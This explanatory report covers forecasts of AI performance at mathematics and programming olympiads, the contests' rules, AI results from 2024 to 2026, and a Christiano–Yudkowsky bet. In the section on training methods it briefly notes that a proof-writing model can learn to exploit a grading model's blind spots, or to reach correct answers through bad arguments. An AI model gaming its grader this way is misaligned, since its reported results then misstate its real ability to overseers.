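# How forecasts of AI wins at mathematics olympiads and programming contests fared

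## The contests and how a forecast is scored

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are yearly timed competitions in which strong students solve hard problems. The IMO is a mathematics contest for school students, the IOI is a programming contest for school students, and the ICPC is a programming contest for university teams. From 2021 on, researchers, forecasters and bettors put dates and probabilities on when AI would match the best humans at these contests. AI did so sooner than most of them expected. In 2022, a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave a 2.3% chance to AI systems scoring at gold-medal level at the IMO, as they did in July 2025. Subject experts in the same study gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting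 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Those numbers look bad, but it is harder to say how bad. "Gold at the IMO" is less clearly defined than it sounds, and a low probability is not a mistake merely because the event happened.

### The three contests

A country may send up to six contestants to the IMO. They must be school students no older than twenty, and each works alone. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses but no notes or calculators. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a full score is 42.

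Contestants earn points for proofs, and one who finds the right number without showing why it is right gets at most 1 of the 7 points, according to the research group Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest. Team leaders and independent markers called coordinators read each script separately, then meet to agree on a score. Each day normally has an easy problem, a medium one and a hard one. Epoch AI judged that problems 1 and 4 might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while problems 3 and 6 are sometimes very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

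The team leaders, sitting as a jury, set the medal cutoffs after the marking. Normally no more than half the contestants win a medal, and golds, silvers and bronzes are in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so gold goes to roughly the top 8%, though in 2025 it went to 72 of 630 contestants, or over 11%. The gold cutoff therefore depends on how well the contestants score that year. It was 32 points in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to the IMO's *Results*, and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, and the other seven years required five. One British contestant won gold in 2026 with exactly the cutoff score, from four complete solutions and a single point on problem 6.

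At the IOI, up to four school students per country compete as individuals. They also have two contest days, each with five hours and three tasks, and each task is worth 100 points. They write programs in C++, and a grading system runs each program on test cases with time and memory limits. The organisers split tasks into subtasks, so contestants routinely earn partial credit. Under the contest rules of the IOI (2025), a contestant may submit up to 50 times per task and keeps the best result on each subtask, so a failed attempt loses them only time. A fair comparison between an AI system and the contestants therefore has to account for how many submissions the system made. The IOI's *Regulations* (2024) set gold at the highest score that at least one twelfth of the contestants reach, so about the same share of contestants win gold as at the IMO.

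ICPC teams have three members, who share one computer for five hours and face ten or more problems. The judges accept or reject each program, with no partial credit. If a team eventually solves a problem, each earlier rejected attempt normally adds 20 minutes to its time. Teams rank by the number of problems solved and then by total time. At the World Finals, gold medals go to the top four teams, out of up to 140 universities that have come through regional rounds. That is under 3% of a full field, so an ICPC gold is much scarcer than an IMO gold. Gold also went to the top four at the 2014 finals, but silver stopped at eighth place then, according to the ICPC's *Qualification rules and prizes*, and now stops at tenth.

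### What "matching top humans" can mean

Forecasts about these contests have had at least four different achievements in view:

- reaching gold level, meaning a score at or above the year's human cutoff (AI systems do not receive actual medals);
- solving the hardest problem on the paper;
- getting full marks;
- beating every human contestant.

AI systems have not always solved problems in the order that humans find them difficult. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed, but failed on problems 3 and 5 and finished one point short of gold. Epoch AI noted that the system solved problem 6 by applying the given property repeatedly in a long, tedious case-by-case analysis, whereas a human would have built up abstract facts about the function. Both of the problems it missed were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and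 could not be solved by that kind of analysis.

The example shows why Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric". The gold cutoff depends only on how humans scored, and humans and AI systems find different problems hard. An AI system can therefore win gold easily if the jury happens to pick problems that are hard for humans but easy for AI, and a better system can miss gold if the selection goes the other way.

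Full marks leave no room for a single weak area. Suppose a system solves any given problem five times out of six, and its successes are independent. It will solve at least five of the six problems about 74% of the time, but all six only 33% of the time. The gap is wider on real exams, because the sixth solution usually has to come from one of the two hard problems. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first 42 out of 42 by an AI model, in July 2026, a year after the best systems scored 35.

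Even a perfect score did not beat every human in 2026. Two American contestants also had perfect scores, according to the MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), and so did one British contestant. The maximum IMO score is 42, so an AI can at best tie with a student who gets full marks. At the ICPC, time separates teams that solve the same number of problems, so an outright win over the whole field is always possible.

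### Two challenges that later questions copied

In 2019 a group that included the computer scientists Daniel Selsam and Leonardo de Moura proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that can win a gold medal. Their version of the contest used Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, which are proofs a computer can check step by step. Under the proposed rules, the AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a Lean proof that the checking program can verify within ten minutes. There is no partial credit. The AI gets the same four and a half hours per paper as a human, with unlimited computing power but no internet access. Its makers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the contest.

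Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, quoted an early wording in which the reason for using Lean was to do away with human judges. Quanta Magazine called the goal a moonshot in September 2020, and de Moura told the magazine that if Lean took part that year, "we'd probably get a zero". In an online exchange the following May (Rute and Morrison, 2021), Morrison suggested setting the bar lower at first, and would have been extremely impressed by a convincing score of 1 out of 42.

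In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets announced the second challenge, backed by a $10 million fund, in *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*. Half the money is for the first publicly shared AI model to perform at gold standard in an approved competition. According to the AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, the model reads the problems in the same form as human contestants and writes solutions that an expert panel can mark. Openness is the condition that matters most for forecasts. To collect one of the smaller progress prizes, a team had to publish its code, methods, data and model parameters.

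In *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, a discussion among members of the Lean community on the day of the launch (Renshaw, Topaz and colleagues, 2023), Jason Rute worried that a technology company might reach gold with a proprietary system and find that it did not count. David Renshaw thought the resulting rush to reproduce the feat in public would be a good outcome. It would be a worse outcome for someone holding a bet. The market described in Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* is ostensibly about whether "any AI" wins gold, but its resolution sources are the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, which both require open models.

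The Grand Challenge rules were also never quite final, since the organisers had labelled them a preliminary proposal. When AI reached gold level in July 2025, one participant in a discussion (Thaman and Buzzard, 2025) said that nobody had officially set formal rules. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that the intent had "absolutely" been to require theorem provers and open-source methods.

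### Formal and ordinary-language proofs

A formal proof leaves no room for argument about whether it is correct, but somebody must first translate the problem into Lean. In 2024, staff at Google DeepMind (2024) did this by hand before their system began. Buzzard complained in 2023 that two of the three problems on that year's first day asked contestants to determine a set, and that he had never worked out how to formalise such a task. If the task is to find all integers with a certain property, a computer will accept "the set of all integers with that property" because it is a true answer, but a human marker would give it no marks. One proposal was to have a person check the answer and a computer check the proof. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) noted that all five of that year's non-geometry problems were of the "determine" type. He added that AI developers who report formal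 results should agree on one shared Lean version of the problems so that their results can be compared.

Proofs in ordinary language avoid the translation but need judges. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a clean solution along expected lines is quick to mark, but with a messy or unusual one the coordinators must work out whether the argument holds, how large any gap is and how many points to deduct for it. Joseph Myers pointed out in the 2023 discussion that an AI could submit a thousand-page proof, far more than any student could write in the time, and that the rules would need a length limit.

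### Why new problems matter

Language models are trained on large collections of text that include old olympiad problems and their solutions, so a good score on a published test may reflect memorization. The IMO offers some protection, because proposed problems should be new and everyone who has seen the chosen ones must keep them secret until the contest is over. The IOI quarantines contestants from anyone who knows the tasks. A model whose training ended before the contest cannot have learned from the solutions, which is one reason the Grand Challenge required release before the first day.

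This limits the risk but does not remove it, because problem setters sometimes take an olympiad problem from real research, and a model may have read the obscure article that contains the trick. Epoch AI's example was a 2025 US olympiad problem related to a niche topic called Gabriel graphs. Language models recognised the connection, but that was not enough to solve the problem. Fresh problems also do not rule out human help. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported a 2025 statement by the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, that the organisation could not validate the AI developers' methods, including how much computing power they used or whether humans were involved.

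### Scoring a probability

Once everyone agrees that an event has happened, one can score the forecasts. The log score measures how surprising the outcome was given the forecast. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the score is −log₂ p bits, and lower is better. Each halving of p adds one bit.

| Probability given to the event | Cost if it happens (bits) | Cost if it does not (bits) |
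|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.42 |
| 12.5% | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| 8.6% | 3.5 | 0.13 |
| 2.3% | 5.4 | 0.03 |

The rule is deliberately lopsided. A low probability lowers the penalty slightly if the event doesn't happen and raises it sharply if it does, and a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Forecasters also minimize their average penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected penalty is −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p.

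Many of the forecasts were dates instead of probabilities, which makes them harder to score. A median of 2030 implies at most a 50% chance by July 2025, and so a loss of at least 1 bit. The exact loss depends on the rest of the forecaster's distribution, which forecasters often didn't write down.

One event is weaker evidence about a forecaster than the 5.4 bits might suggest. Someone who gives many well-judged 2.3% forecasts should see about one in 43 of them come true, and the IMO could have been that one. A single event can still shift the odds between people who disagreed beforehand. The experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a reader who had trusted both groups equally on this question should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Compared with someone who said 50%, the superforecasters lose by about 22 to 1, which is hard to dismiss. But someone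 who said 99% would score best, even if they say 99% about every AI milestone, and it takes other questions to detect that habit.

Accuracy is better judged over many events than by collecting more forecasts of the same one, because a hundred people who missed the July 2025 IMO result were all wrong about a single event. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study produced 38 resolved questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. Across all of them, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, despite the gap between the two groups on the IMO.

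## What AI systems scored from 2022 to 2026

In February 2022 the best AI systems were about average at programming contests and could do very little at the IMO. That month DeepMind announced AlphaCode. Its average rank over ten contests on the programming competition website Codeforces was in the top 54.3%, slightly worse than the median entrant. That month OpenAI also announced a Lean prover that had solved two problems adapted from the IMO. By the end of July 2026, several AI models had full marks on that summer's IMO paper.

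The table lists the main results in between. For contests that award gold by score, the number in brackets is the lowest score that won a human contestant gold.

| Contest | System | Score | Time and tools | Who marked it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 (29) | Up to three days per problem; staff translated the problems by hand | Two mathematicians, under IMO rules | Unreleased at the time |
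| IOI 2024 | OpenAI's o1-ioi | 213 of 600 (below gold) | Contest time; 50 submissions per task | IOI grading system | Unreleased |
| IOI 2024, after the event | OpenAI's o3 | 395.64 of 600 (above gold) | 50 submissions per task | OpenAI, with the contest's tests | Public from April 2025 |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 (35) | Contest time; no tools or internet | Three former IMO medallists | Unreleased |
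| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 (35) | Contest time; no tools or internet | IMO coordinators | Weaker version public from August 2025 |
| IMO 2025 | ByteDance's Seed Prover | 30 of 42 (35) | Up to three days per problem; Lean | Lean and the IMO | Proofs published |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning models | Sixth place if ranked with the 330 humans (above gold) | Contest time; 50 submissions per task | IOI grading system | Unreleased |
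| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 and an experimental model | 12 of 12 problems | Five hours | ICPC judging system | GPT-5 public |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | Five hours | ICPC judging system | Advanced version unreleased |
| IMO 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 (29) | Set time limit; Python; no human help | IMO organisers | Related preview open from August 2026 |
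| IMO 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 of 42 (29) | — | Huawei announced the score | — |
| IMO 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 42 of 42 (29) | No tools; limit on length of output | Anthropic reported the score | Public |
| IMO 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 42 (29) | Best of several attempts per problem | Other AI models | Public |
| IMO 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 of 42 (29) | Best of several attempts per problem | Other AI models | Open weights |

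"Open weights" means that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it.

### Specialised systems, 2022 to 2024

For each problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs, ran them on the small example tests in the problem statement, and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. It then grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on other inputs and submitted at most ten. Most of the generated programs were wrong, but this didn't matter much because running a program is an easy way to check it.

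A mathematical proof comes with no example tests, but a computer can check one written in a formal language. The first strong olympiad systems used such checks.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, handled only plane geometry. It combined a language model with a deduction engine, a conventional program that derives every consequence it can from the known properties of a diagram. When the engine could not reach the conclusion, the language model suggested an extra point or line, which is often the creative step in a geometry problem. The engine then ran again on the enlarged diagram, and this cycle repeated until it reached the conclusion. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from past IMOs, and the average human gold medallist would have solved 25.9. But an IMO paper normally has only one or two geometry problems, so even a perfect geometry program would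 normally earn only 7 or 14 points out of 42.

AlphaProof was built for the other subjects and worked in Lean. Google DeepMind first used a language model to translate about a million ordinary-language problems into Lean. It then trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and Lean checked the attempts, so no human had to judge them. The successful proofs went back into training. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations on a contest problem, tried to prove them, and applied what it learned to the original.

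The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad exams were on 16 and 17 July, and Google DeepMind announced its result on 25 July. AlphaProof solved problems 1 and 2, as well as problem 6, which only five contestants solved. An improved AlphaGeometry solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version of it. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 points.

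By July 2024 AI could solve the hardest problem on an IMO paper and was one point short of gold. But it worked under much more generous conditions than a contestant does. Some solutions took up to three days, and the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that people had translated the problems by hand. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have thought that AI would need years to do without the extra time and the translation.

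### Gold level in July 2025

On 19 July 2025, three days after the second exam of that year's IMO in Australia, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42. The model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to a post by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. It had two sessions of four and a half hours, he wrote, with no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists each graded the proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

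Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. It too worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and Willison noted that it also had no tools or internet access. This time IMO coordinators marked the solutions. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points in a statement carried by Dawn (2025) and called the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

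Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem. Their scores of 35 exactly matched the gold cutoff, so losing one point would have left either system just below gold, as in 2024. Both companies published the proofs, so anyone with the necessary mathematics could check whether they deserved those points.

This was useful because the marking was less orderly than the word "official" suggests. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Coordinators mark contestants' scripts using confidential marking schemes and compare notes to keep the marks consistent. There was also no formal agreement about how AI systems could take part. Five complete, published proofs still seem clearly to be a gold-level performance, whether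 or not the results satisfied particular bets.

Some other entrants still used Lean. Harmonic, an American startup, solved five of the six problems, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, solved four, according to Scientific American. ByteDance scored 30 points, a silver-level result. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover Announcement* reported that a geometry module proved problem 2 in 2 seconds, while problem 5 took one day and problems 3 and 4 took three days each. The proof of problem 3 ran to 2,000 lines of formal code and that of problem 4 to 4,000, though problem 4 is normally one of the easy ones. The Lean approach had improved since 2024, but it was still slow and was no longer the best available.

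Members of the public could not yet get comparable results. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests language models on newly held contests, found that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO, which is at most 16 points, when bronze required 19. Across all the project's contests, which mostly ask for a final answer, the best of these models outperformed the top 1% of human participants. Writing a full proof was evidently a different skill from finding the answer. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model available before the IMO, did solve one fairly hard problem when the best of four attempts counted.

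In August 2025 Google released a faster version of Deep Think to subscribers and gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians. The faster version performed at bronze level on the 2025 IMO paper. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, the first openly downloadable model at gold level, about four months after the best private systems reached that level. It solved five of the paper's six problems. Other open models later scored 35 points on the same paper by generating many candidate proofs, criticising and repairing them, and holding a tournament to pick one. The open models were all tested on problems that had been public for months, so their scores are weaker evidence than a result from the week of the contest.

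### How the method changed

The systems that reached gold level in 2025 were reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They worked from the same problem text that students receive and needed no formal version.

Part of the change was longer thinking. In the announcement of OpenAI's result, Wei compared four tests by the time a top human needs for each problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute for MATH (a 2021 set of competition problems with short answers), 10 minutes for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 100 minutes for the IMO. In an interview for Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI researchers described the same progression in their own evaluations and said that ChatGPT had also moved from quick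 questions to longer tasks.

Checking proofs was the harder part. Sheryl Hsu, one of the researchers, said in the interview that earlier reasoning models had been very good at tasks that are easy to verify. If the answer to a problem is a single number, a program can mark millions of attempts, and the model can be trained on those marks through reinforcement learning. But such a program can't mark a three-page proof. A model that learns only from final answers may also learn to reach the right number by a bad argument, which would earn almost no marks at the IMO.

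OpenAI gave few details of how it had dealt with this. The Decoder reported that the company had combined new advances in reinforcement learning with a lot of computing while the model worked on the problems, and had not trained the model specifically for the IMO. Google DeepMind's system was somewhat less general. It explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them. According to the announcement that Willison quoted, its developers had trained it on theorem-proving data and given it good solutions to past problems and some general hints on how to approach the IMO.

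DeepSeek did publish its method, which shows how training can work without Lean. The company first trained a language model to grade proofs, then trained a second model to write them, rewarding it for high grades from the first. It also rewarded the second model for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before submitting them. Unlike Lean, a grading model can overlook a certain kind of mistake, and the model that writes the proofs will then learn to make that mistake.

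### Full marks in July 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July, according to Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). It had 666 contestants from 117 teams. Within days of the closing ceremony on 20 July, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote, which runs the social network Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores.

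The conditions for RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, are better documented than those for Huawei's system, Celia. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse story. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that they gave the model 7 points for each of the six problems and called it the first AI model to receive full marks from the IMO's own markers. Huawei announced that Celia had also solved all six problems, but RedNote's account of the marking covers only its own entry.

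The way dots-note-3.0 worked follows from the developments of the previous year. It read the original problem files, reasoned in ordinary language, and could use Python to explore examples, a tool that the 2025 systems did not have. 机器之心 describes a loop with three stages:

1. The model writes several candidate proofs along different lines.
2. It examines them for missing conditions, logical jumps and loose arguments, and suggests improvements.
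3. It revises the proofs, combines what it has learned from several rounds, and either submits a complete solution or goes back to the second stage.

The model did not use Lean at any stage, so it had to detect on its own when a step failed in a boundary case or relied on a theorem that doesn't exist.

Problem 3, a combinatorics problem, was probably the best test of whether AI had overcome its earlier weakness. Google DeepMind's systems missed two problems in 2024 and everybody's systems missed one in 2025, all of them in combinatorics. Problem 3 described a two-player game in which one player cuts up pieces of wood. Human contestants commonly turned it into a question about which parts of a network are connected. According to Wang Qiantong, a gold medallist at the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, dots-note-3.0 instead chose a sequence of ever shorter pieces and proved by induction that one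 player's loss could never exceed a certain bound, however the other player cut. Strong students found the problem difficult. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that the six members of the US team, which came second overall, earned 27 of a possible 42 points on it.

RedNote's model was not public at the time of the exam. Chen reported that it was still in beta, that it was the lightest of three models in its family, and that the company promised to release it openly "in the near future". On 14 August the company released dots3-note preview, a model in the same series. It has 280 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at any one time, according to 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026). That is small by the standards of leading models. However, people who download it do not get the system that scored 42. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026)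 pointed out that RedNote's developers had built internal software around a branch of the model to generate proofs repeatedly and use tools to evaluate and improve them.

Other perfect scores soon followed from models that had not entered the contest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, eight days after the second exam, includes an evaluation on the 2026 IMO. The model scored 42 without tools or additional software to organise its work, according to MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 benchmarks explained*. Anthropic asked it for a rigorous, self-contained proof of each problem, at its highest thinking setting and with output limited to 256,000 tokens (word fragments). One solution reached that limit, so Anthropic had the model try again with less thinking. The model's training data ended in May 2026, two months before the problems became public.

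Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems himself to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose model is Kimi K3. He reported that each scored 42 points, according to GMA Network.

*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, from the coding-tool maker Cline, reports a larger comparison of eight models on the six problems, in which Kimi K3 scored 35. Two AI models graded the proofs, and a third settled disagreements. The graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions but were not told which model had written each proof.

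| Model | Score | Complete solutions | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 6 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 5 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 4 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 3 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 3 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 3 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | 1 | $0.23 |

In Cline's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with no special olympiad training, reached gold level for 12 cents. However, Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, whereas a student hands in one script. A model that solves a given problem half the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, so this method can inflate scores considerably. DeepSeek's 30 points also included 9 for incomplete work on three problems. The cutoff was 29, so losing two of those 9 points would have put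 the model below gold. The 12 cents covers only the best run.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is less sensitive to all this, because the graders found six complete proofs and the score did not depend on partial credit. Cline also noted that three other groups had obtained a perfect score with the same model under different settings. The disagreement over Kimi K3 shows how much a score can vary between set-ups, but the full marks from RedNote, Anthropic and several outside testers are very unlikely all to be mistaken.

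Seven human contestants also had perfect papers in Shanghai, so the best AI systems only tied with the best students.

### Programming contests

In programming, AI beat all human competitors ten months before it got full marks at the IMO. AlphaCode's results in 2022 were mediocre. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, performed better than an estimated 85% of entrants on Codeforces in December 2023. Like AlphaCode, it generated a very large number of programs and filtered them.

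OpenAI made the first serious attempt at the IOI in September 2024 with o1-ioi, a reasoning model given extra training in programming. It described the attempt in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Like the human contestants, the model had ten hours for the six tasks and 50 submissions per task. It generated thousands of programs for each task, and a procedure designed by OpenAI's staff grouped them by behaviour, ranked them and chose which to submit. The model scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. With randomly chosen submissions, it would have averaged 156.

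OpenAI then let the same model make 10,000 submissions per task, and its score rose to 362.14, above the gold cutoff. Correct programs had mostly been among those the model generated, but it had failed to select them. Calling this result gold level would be misleading, because students cannot make 10,000 submissions per task.

The newer o3 closed most of this gap without the hand-designed procedure. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that o3 scored 395.64 on the same tasks with the normal limit of 50 submissions, in a test five months after the contest had finished. OpenAI generated about a thousand programs per task and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. During training, o3 had also learned to check its programs. For some tasks it wrote a simple, slow program that was clearly correct and compared its output with that of the fast program intended for submission, as human contestants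 do.

OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI's online track for AI systems and announced the result on 11 August. Its system would have placed sixth among the 330 human contestants, well above the gold cutoff. It had the same five hours per day and 50 submissions as they did, with no internet access. OpenAI said that it used several general-purpose reasoning models and had trained none of them specifically for the IOI. The only special software chose which programs to submit and connected the system to the contest's servers. In October 2025, researchers at the chip company Nvidia reported that an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, could also reach gold level on the 2025 tasks by generating thousands of programs and running a tournament among them.

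The ICPC World Finals followed on 4 September 2025 in Baku, with 139 university teams and 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 within the five-hour limit. It solved 11 on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the last. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, produced 11 of the solutions, and an experimental reasoning model produced the other. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems.

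Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, which would have put it in second place. It solved eight of them within 45 minutes. Its solutions included problem C, which no human team had solved. The ICPC supervised both companies and judged their programs on its own system, but did not include them in the official ranking. The companies announced their results on 17 September.

AtCoder, a Japanese company, holds yearly World Tour Finals, and one division gives contestants ten hours to work on a single optimisation problem. The problem has no perfect answer, so contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out. In Tokyo on 16 July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak finished first and OpenAI's system second, ahead of the other eleven human finalists. This result suggests that the best human was still better than AI at a long search for a slightly better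 approach, in the same week that AI reached gold level at the IMO.

### When each threshold fell

The next table dates the achievements that forecasters had in view. Months refer to the contest or, for the IOI, to OpenAI's announcement.

| Achievement | IMO | IOI | ICPC World Finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold level | July 2025 | August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Hardest problem | July 2024, with up to three days of computing | No clear date | September 2025 |
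| Full marks | July 2026 | Not at the 2025 contest | September 2025 |
| Ahead of every human | Not reached; seven students tied in 2026 | Not at the 2025 contest | September 2025 |

Some of the dates change if the criteria are read more strictly or more loosely. The date for gold level at the IOI could be February 2025 if o3's score on the previous year's tasks counts. If an open model is required at the IMO, the date could be November 2025, when DeepSeek published its result on that summer's problems, or July 2026, when open models reached gold level on new ones.

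AI systems did not reach these milestones in the order one would expect if difficulty were a single scale. At the IMO, AI solved the hardest problem a year before it reached gold level, and took another year to get full marks. At the ICPC, it passed every threshold on the same afternoon.

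## Wagers between named people

The best-known bet on these contests was between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who competed at the IMO in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe. They bet on whether AI would reach gold level at the IMO and whether it would solve the hardest problem. They staked credibility instead of money, and the bet was part of a broader disagreement about AI.

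Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world. In September 2021 they debated "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay in which Christiano had argued that several years of unusually fast economic growth would come first. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change with less warning. They looked for nearer events that one of them thought much more likely than the other did, but most candidates were useless. Yudkowsky named a few that seemed more likely to him on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single model, but nobody could settle those within a few years. They could make dated predictions about AI proving theorems.

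### How they reached their numbers

In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that theorem proving seemed to have a lot of unused potential. He suspected that the field needed its own version of the neural-network-guided search behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He would not have been surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, or by an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. He added that he hadn't looked at any performance data.

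Christiano's first reaction was to put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1%. A reader pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky answered that his own figure was at least 16%. After hearing this, Christiano raised his figure for 2024 to 2% and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Yudkowsky later described his answer as looking at somebody else's forecast, finding it ridiculous and doubling it, so the 16% reflected an unwillingness to be as confident as everyone else rather than a calculation.

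Yudkowsky gave a general argument for that unwillingness. He said that people who predict AI will not do a particular thing within five or ten years are right most of the time, because it happens only once, but that they tend to keep predicting this until it is about two years away. He doubted that anybody could reliably rule out an advance further ahead than that. Christiano replied that it depends on how long and steady a trend there is to extrapolate. He could forecast theorem proving only a fairly short way ahead, because it had received little investment, it had hardly any benchmarks, and a serious effort could increase the computing power by several orders of magnitude.

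He then went through ten past papers, from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive automatic prover would do on each. He had remembered that gold usually took five solutions out of six, but found that four had been enough more often than he thought. He judged gold unlikely on four of the papers, tough but possible on another four, and imaginable on the other two, from 2011 and 2015. This review, rather than any new AI result, led him to double his estimate to 8%.

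### Christiano's argument and the replies to it

In February 2022, when OpenAI announced its Lean prover, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025, provided that it was built before the contest and kept to the Grand Challenge's time limits. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions. Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%, and no figure for the hardest problem.

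Christiano was confident mainly about the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method. Human contestants who can solve those tend to win gold, but he expected the link to be much weaker for machines. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, problems 2 and 5 sometimes yield to brute force, and he thought most geometry problems needed no AI at all if somebody tried hard enough. A program with these abilities but no ingenuity might win bronze or silver in a normal year. But it would get four yearly attempts, and the jury might set a paper that suited it in one of them. He thought such luck accounted for most of the chance of gold. Spread evenly over four contests, his 8% is about 2% per contest, and Yudkowsky's 16% is a little over 4%.

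One commenter, a former IMO silver medallist, had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest considered harder than the IMO. They thought an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, by more than Christiano's ratio of two to one. They argued that juries avoid problems that strong students could solve by laborious calculation during the exam, but don't mind if the calculation would take many hours, which a computer could manage. Existing programs for solving systems of polynomial equations should therefore handle most IMO geometry, once somebody had turned the problem into algebra. On a paper with two geometry problems, those would earn 14 points. The easiest combinatorics problem and one problem in algebra or number theory would bring the total to 28, which is enough for gold in some years. The commenter thought a dedicated program might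 score 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving problem 6, which was in combinatorics.

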